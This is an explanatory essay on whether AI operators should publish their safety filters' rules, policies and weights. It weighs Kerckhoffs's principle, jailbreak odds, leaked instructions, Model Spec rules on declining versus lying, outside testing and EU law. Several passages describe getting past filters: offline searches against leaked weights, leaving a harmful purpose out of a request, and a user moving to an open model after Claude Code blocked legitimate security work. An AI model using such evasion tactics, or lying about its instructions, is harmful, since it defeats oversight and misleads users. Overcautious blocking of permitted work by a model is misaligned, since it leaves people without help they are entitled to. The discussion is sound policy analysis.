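| The weights | Nothing for most people, but researchers can look for biases | Unlimited tests in private |

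Honest users get most of their benefit from the items in the first four rows, while someone probing the filter gains most from the full instructions and the weights. The pharmacy could publish the sentence "Our assistant does not discuss safety notices before they are public" without revealing anything about product 417, because any pharmacy could publish it at any time. Publishing an instruction that names product 417 would reveal the recall.

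Some details of a filter are useful only in combination. A threshold of 0.5 is no use to someone who can't see how the filter scores a message. But if the filter is an open guard model that judges text against the operator's policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, publishing the exact policy lets anyone run nearly the same filter themselves. A paraphrased summary reveals less, because a filter rebuilt from it would differ on borderline requests.

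### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now state this as the rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The rule works because a key is random, short and easy to replace. Someone who knows every detail of a cipher with a 128-bit key still has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try. If a key leaks, its owners pick another and the cipher is as strong as before. Publishing the method also lets outside experts find faults that the designers missed.

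A safety filter mistakenly lets some harmful requests through, and it stays secure only as long as nobody knows which ones. It has no key, but its weights are the closest equivalent, since the operator can keep them secret and replace them by retraining. However, every verdict reveals a little about the filter, which is how Yao and colleagues could build their copy, while a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key however many messages an observer collects. Retraining is also slower than changing a key, and a new filter trained on similar examples will probably repeat some of the old one's mistakes.

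So the principle doesn't show that a filter would be just as safe with its weights published. It is still good advice for designers, who should expect the rules to leak and make sure the damage would be tolerable. An operator can estimate that damage by giving one group of testers the full instructions and another only the public policy. If the first group gets through far more often, the filter depends heavily on secrecy, and the operator can add other defences before a leak happens.

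### The case for withholding details

Secrecy forces people to run their tests on the live service, where the operator can see them. Suppose that one in 200 wordings of a harmful request gets past the filter, and that the operator closes an account after 20 flags. If each wording has the same independent chance, someone without inside information succeeds before the account closes with probability

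$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the same person had the filter's weights, they could search for a message that gets past it on their own computer, and the first message the operator saw would probably be one that worked. Secrecy protects less if accounts are easy to open, since ten accounts would raise their chance of success to about 63%. An operator that uses an unmodified open guard model has already lost some of this protection, because anyone can practise on a copy.

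Publishing detailed rules can also be dangerous. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) notes that some policies against revealing hazardous information can contain that information. A rule that lists the steps a filter must not let a model explain would give a useful outline to anyone trying to carry them out.

An operator that is unsure whether to publish a detail can withhold it now and publish it later, but can't make it secret again once it is public. That favours caution at launch, when nobody knows how well the filter works. It is a weaker reason for keeping the same details secret years later.

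### The case against relying on secrecy

Secrets about AI systems get out, sometimes through the systems themselves. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of the model's values late in 2025. The model had apparently memorised the description in training, as it was not in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained Claude on the document, and in January 2026 it published the full text, which it called a constitution, for anyone to reuse. The document contained principles for the main model rather than a filter's rules, so the leak helped attackers less than a leaked classifier would. But a company that had relied on the document staying secret would have been wrong within weeks of the model's release.

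People can also find a filter's weaknesses without reading its rules. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June by prompting the model. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expects more jailbreaks. The company therefore combines its filters with trained refusals and later reviews of how people use its models. Secrecy can delay an attack on one of these layers, but it doesn't make up for a missing layer.

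Secret rules, like hidden interventions, hinder someone with one urgent question more than they hinder a patient attacker who can collect verdicts. If the written policy is secret, outsiders can count the blocks but can't tell which ones break the operator's own rules.

Together these arguments support publishing the topics, the policy and a good set of examples, after removing anything dangerous in itself. The weights and the full instructions can stay private, provided that someone outside the company can test them. A policy written in plain language doesn't let anyone run the filter at home, so the argument from live testing hardly applies to it. The pharmacy loses almost nothing by publishing its one-sentence policy, and customers who read it will know to phone a pharmacist.

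### What companies publish now

With open guard models, the weights can be public while the policy is private, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. The developer publishes the weights, but the operator writes the policy and decides whether to share it, so the operator's customers may be able to download the model without learning what it has been told to block. A guard model with a fixed list of harms is more open about its rules because the list normally comes with the model, but the operator can still choose privately which categories to enforce.

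Anthropic publishes the topics its filters cover, an outline of the policy and a few examples. For cybersecurity, it classifies a request to build a chain of software exploits as clearly harmful and a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous. Its diagrams show these two categories as neighbouring bands with a safety margin beside them, but have no scale. It has described the rules behind its biology classifier and how it revised them, but has not published the rules themselves.

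The published account leaves it unclear how the filter treats borderline questions. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Fable answers educational questions about biology but passes toxicology questions to a fallback model. A student who wants to know how the venom led to the drug can't tell whether the question counts as biology or toxicology. Publishing one worked example would make this clear and would be of little help to someone planning a poisoning.

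OpenAI's Model Spec has many such examples. In the 2025 version, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if the user asks only for the volume, but refuse if the user says they need the figure to buy enough explosives. Anyone who reads this learns to leave out that purpose. OpenAI accepts this kind of misuse in a similar case, where a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods, because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. Publishing the bomb example does little harm, since the formula for the volume of a sphere is in school textbooks.

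However, the Spec governs the main model, so it doesn't fully describe OpenAI's filters. The 2025 text says that the company may also block specific requests or monitor for unusual activity, and that these measures are outside the document's scope. A request that the Spec permits can still be blocked by a filter whose rules aren't in the Spec.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version groups its guidance under five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rules on whose instructions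 take priority were essentially unchanged.

A published rule also only describes how a model is meant to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure the gap. Outsiders can run tests of this kind only because the rules are public.

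Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in 2024, and Willison compares them to documentation that the providers never thought to publish elsewhere. OpenAI keeps its own private for reasons that include security and misuse, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco. Anthropic's practice suggests that a company can publish its system prompts and still run a commercial chatbot, though a filter's instructions may not be as safe to publish.

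### Declining to reveal instructions and denying them

An operator that keeps its rules private must also decide what the main model may say when a user asks about them. The model can decline to reveal the rules, or it can deny that they exist, which would mislead the user.

The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to keep the text of system prompts private by default. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't show it to customers or mention it. The model should neither confirm nor deny that it has confidential instructions. In one example, its instructions forbid the word "delve" and the user asks whether they contain it. OpenAI marks "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the right reply, "Yes" as a leak, and "No" as a lie.

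The Spec also limits how far a model may follow hidden instructions without mentioning them. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't use miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving only the kilometres counts as misleading. But a developer can switch off this protection by explicitly marking the instruction as confidential.

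The rule against lying has an exception. OpenAI notes that a question can be worded so that even a refusal reveals the secret. The model may then lie as a last resort, if lying is strictly necessary to protect information explicitly marked as confidential, or if the user is clearly trying to trick it into revealing its instructions.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to share a system prompt, but should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines outside the constitution, for example on cybersecurity requests and jailbreaking strategies, but these should never conflict with it.

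Whether the pharmacy's assistant declines to discuss its instructions or denies what they contain could affect a customer's health. Suppose the instructions do cover the recall, and a customer asks, "Have you been told not to talk about 417?" Answering "No" would protect the secret for a while, but it could also persuade the customer to keep taking a faulty medicine. The assistant could instead reply, "I can't discuss my instructions, but a pharmacist can help you with any product," which deceives nobody and tells the customer where to get help.

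Like any fixed message, that reply hides the recall only if the assistant gives it for every product. Customers then can't learn anything about 417 from the refusal, so the situation in which OpenAI would allow a lie doesn't arise. But the assistant also can't reassure customers whose medicines are fine.

If the pharmacy has kept the recall out of the assistant's instructions, the assistant can truthfully say that it only has information about public notices. It still shouldn't say there is no recall, because there could be one that isn't public.

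### Testing by outsiders

Someone outside the company can check a secret filter without publishing it. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June update. It says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has also promised to let designated government partners test new models and their safeguards before a broad release, to tell them about significant jailbreaks, and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response.

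Testing by a security agency is better than asking the public to trust the company, but it covers only part of the problem. The agency mainly wants to know what gets through, and has less reason to count the virologists and programmers whom the filter blocks by mistake. The testers could also run a set of harmless requests and publish the share that the filter blocked. Honest users could then see how often the filter makes this mistake, without anyone learning where the boundary lies.

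Programmes for reporting flaws have the same bias. In June, Anthropic announced one on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

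Publishing a filter's instructions could raise a weakness's score on the last criterion by making the weakness easier to find. The scale doesn't cover wrongful blocks. A company could rank those on a similar scale, by how many people they affect, how much work they stop and whether the user has an alternative, and reward people who report the worst ones.

Appeals help people whom the filter has wrongly blocked, but each appeal decides only one case, often after the user needed the answer. Appeals work much better when the policy is public, because a blocked programmer can then quote the rule that allows defensive work. Without knowing the rules, the programmer can do little more than complain.

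### Access for verified professionals

Publishing an explanation of a filter's rules does not help people who need what the filter blocks. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists and others in the field access to Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. With such programs, a company checks the person sending the messages instead of guessing the purpose of each one, so the wording of a message matters less.

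The complaints are about what applicants must give up. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they help build. Claude Code found one with a simple fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected that getting an exemption requires waiting several business days and providing an identity card or passport, with no guarantee of approval. Applicants also lose any exemption from data retention, under which Anthropic would not store what they send.

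Checking an applicant's identity takes time, and a provider that grants looser filters has good reason to keep records in case of misuse. But a business that has promised its customers that no outside company will store their data can't apply, whatever its purpose, and a wait of days doesn't suit someone responding to an attack. A provider could reduce both problems by approving companies before an emergency and keeping records only of flagged exchanges, though keeping fewer records would make gradual misuse harder to spot.

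./techtipsy finished the job with GLM 5.3, an openly available model that confirmed the problem and helped fix it. The engineer argues that criminals can do the same, so the filter stops only those who ask permission. This holds for tasks that open models do equally well, as one did here, but not for attacks that only the strongest closed models can carry out, which Anthropic says it most wants to prevent. The post is one angry account, but it shows that a filter can drive users to a model with no such filter. A count of false positives doesn't measure that loss, and Anthropic's statistics won't include the user's later requests unless they tell the company.

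This problem is easier for the pharmacy because its professionals are already on a register. Staff could sign in to see pending notices, while the public assistant would keep running without access to them. People who need the sensitive detail for their work would then have it, and the pharmacy would have no reason to publish it early or make the assistant lie.

### What European law requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting service (one that stores information at its users' request) must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a user's content for being illegal or breaking its terms. The duty covers removing or demoting a post and suspending an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, how to challenge it and, where relevant, whether the service used automated means.

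The act doesn't mention chatbots, and this duty is a poor fit for an ordinary refusal, because Article 17 covers information that the user provided, while a filter that blocks an answer withholds text that the main model would have written. Article 17 is more likely to apply if a chatbot company suspends an account over what someone typed, or removes a conversation that the user had shared publicly. Even then, the company would first have to count as a hosting service for that part of its product. A chatbot that searches the web may raise questions under the act's rules for search engines, but those rules don't by themselves make Article 17 apply.

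If the pharmacy's website hosted customer reviews and its filter removed one that mentioned a recall, Article 17 would probably require the pharmacy to give the reviewer an explanation. It probably wouldn't require one for the customer whose question about milk went unanswered. Where the duty applies, the operator has to identify the rule and the facts behind its decision, but doesn't have to disclose the classifier's instructions, threshold or weights.

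The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes no general duty to explain why a chatbot refused. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal to discuss milk would not qualify, but a decision based on a filter inside a system that screens job applicants might.

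For the largest models, the act relies on oversight by regulators. Companies that supply general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it against deliberate attacks and reduce the risks it finds. Regulators must protect any trade secrets they receive. A regulator can therefore learn much more about a filter than its users can, but this oversight doesn't give an explanation to a user who has been wrongly blocked.
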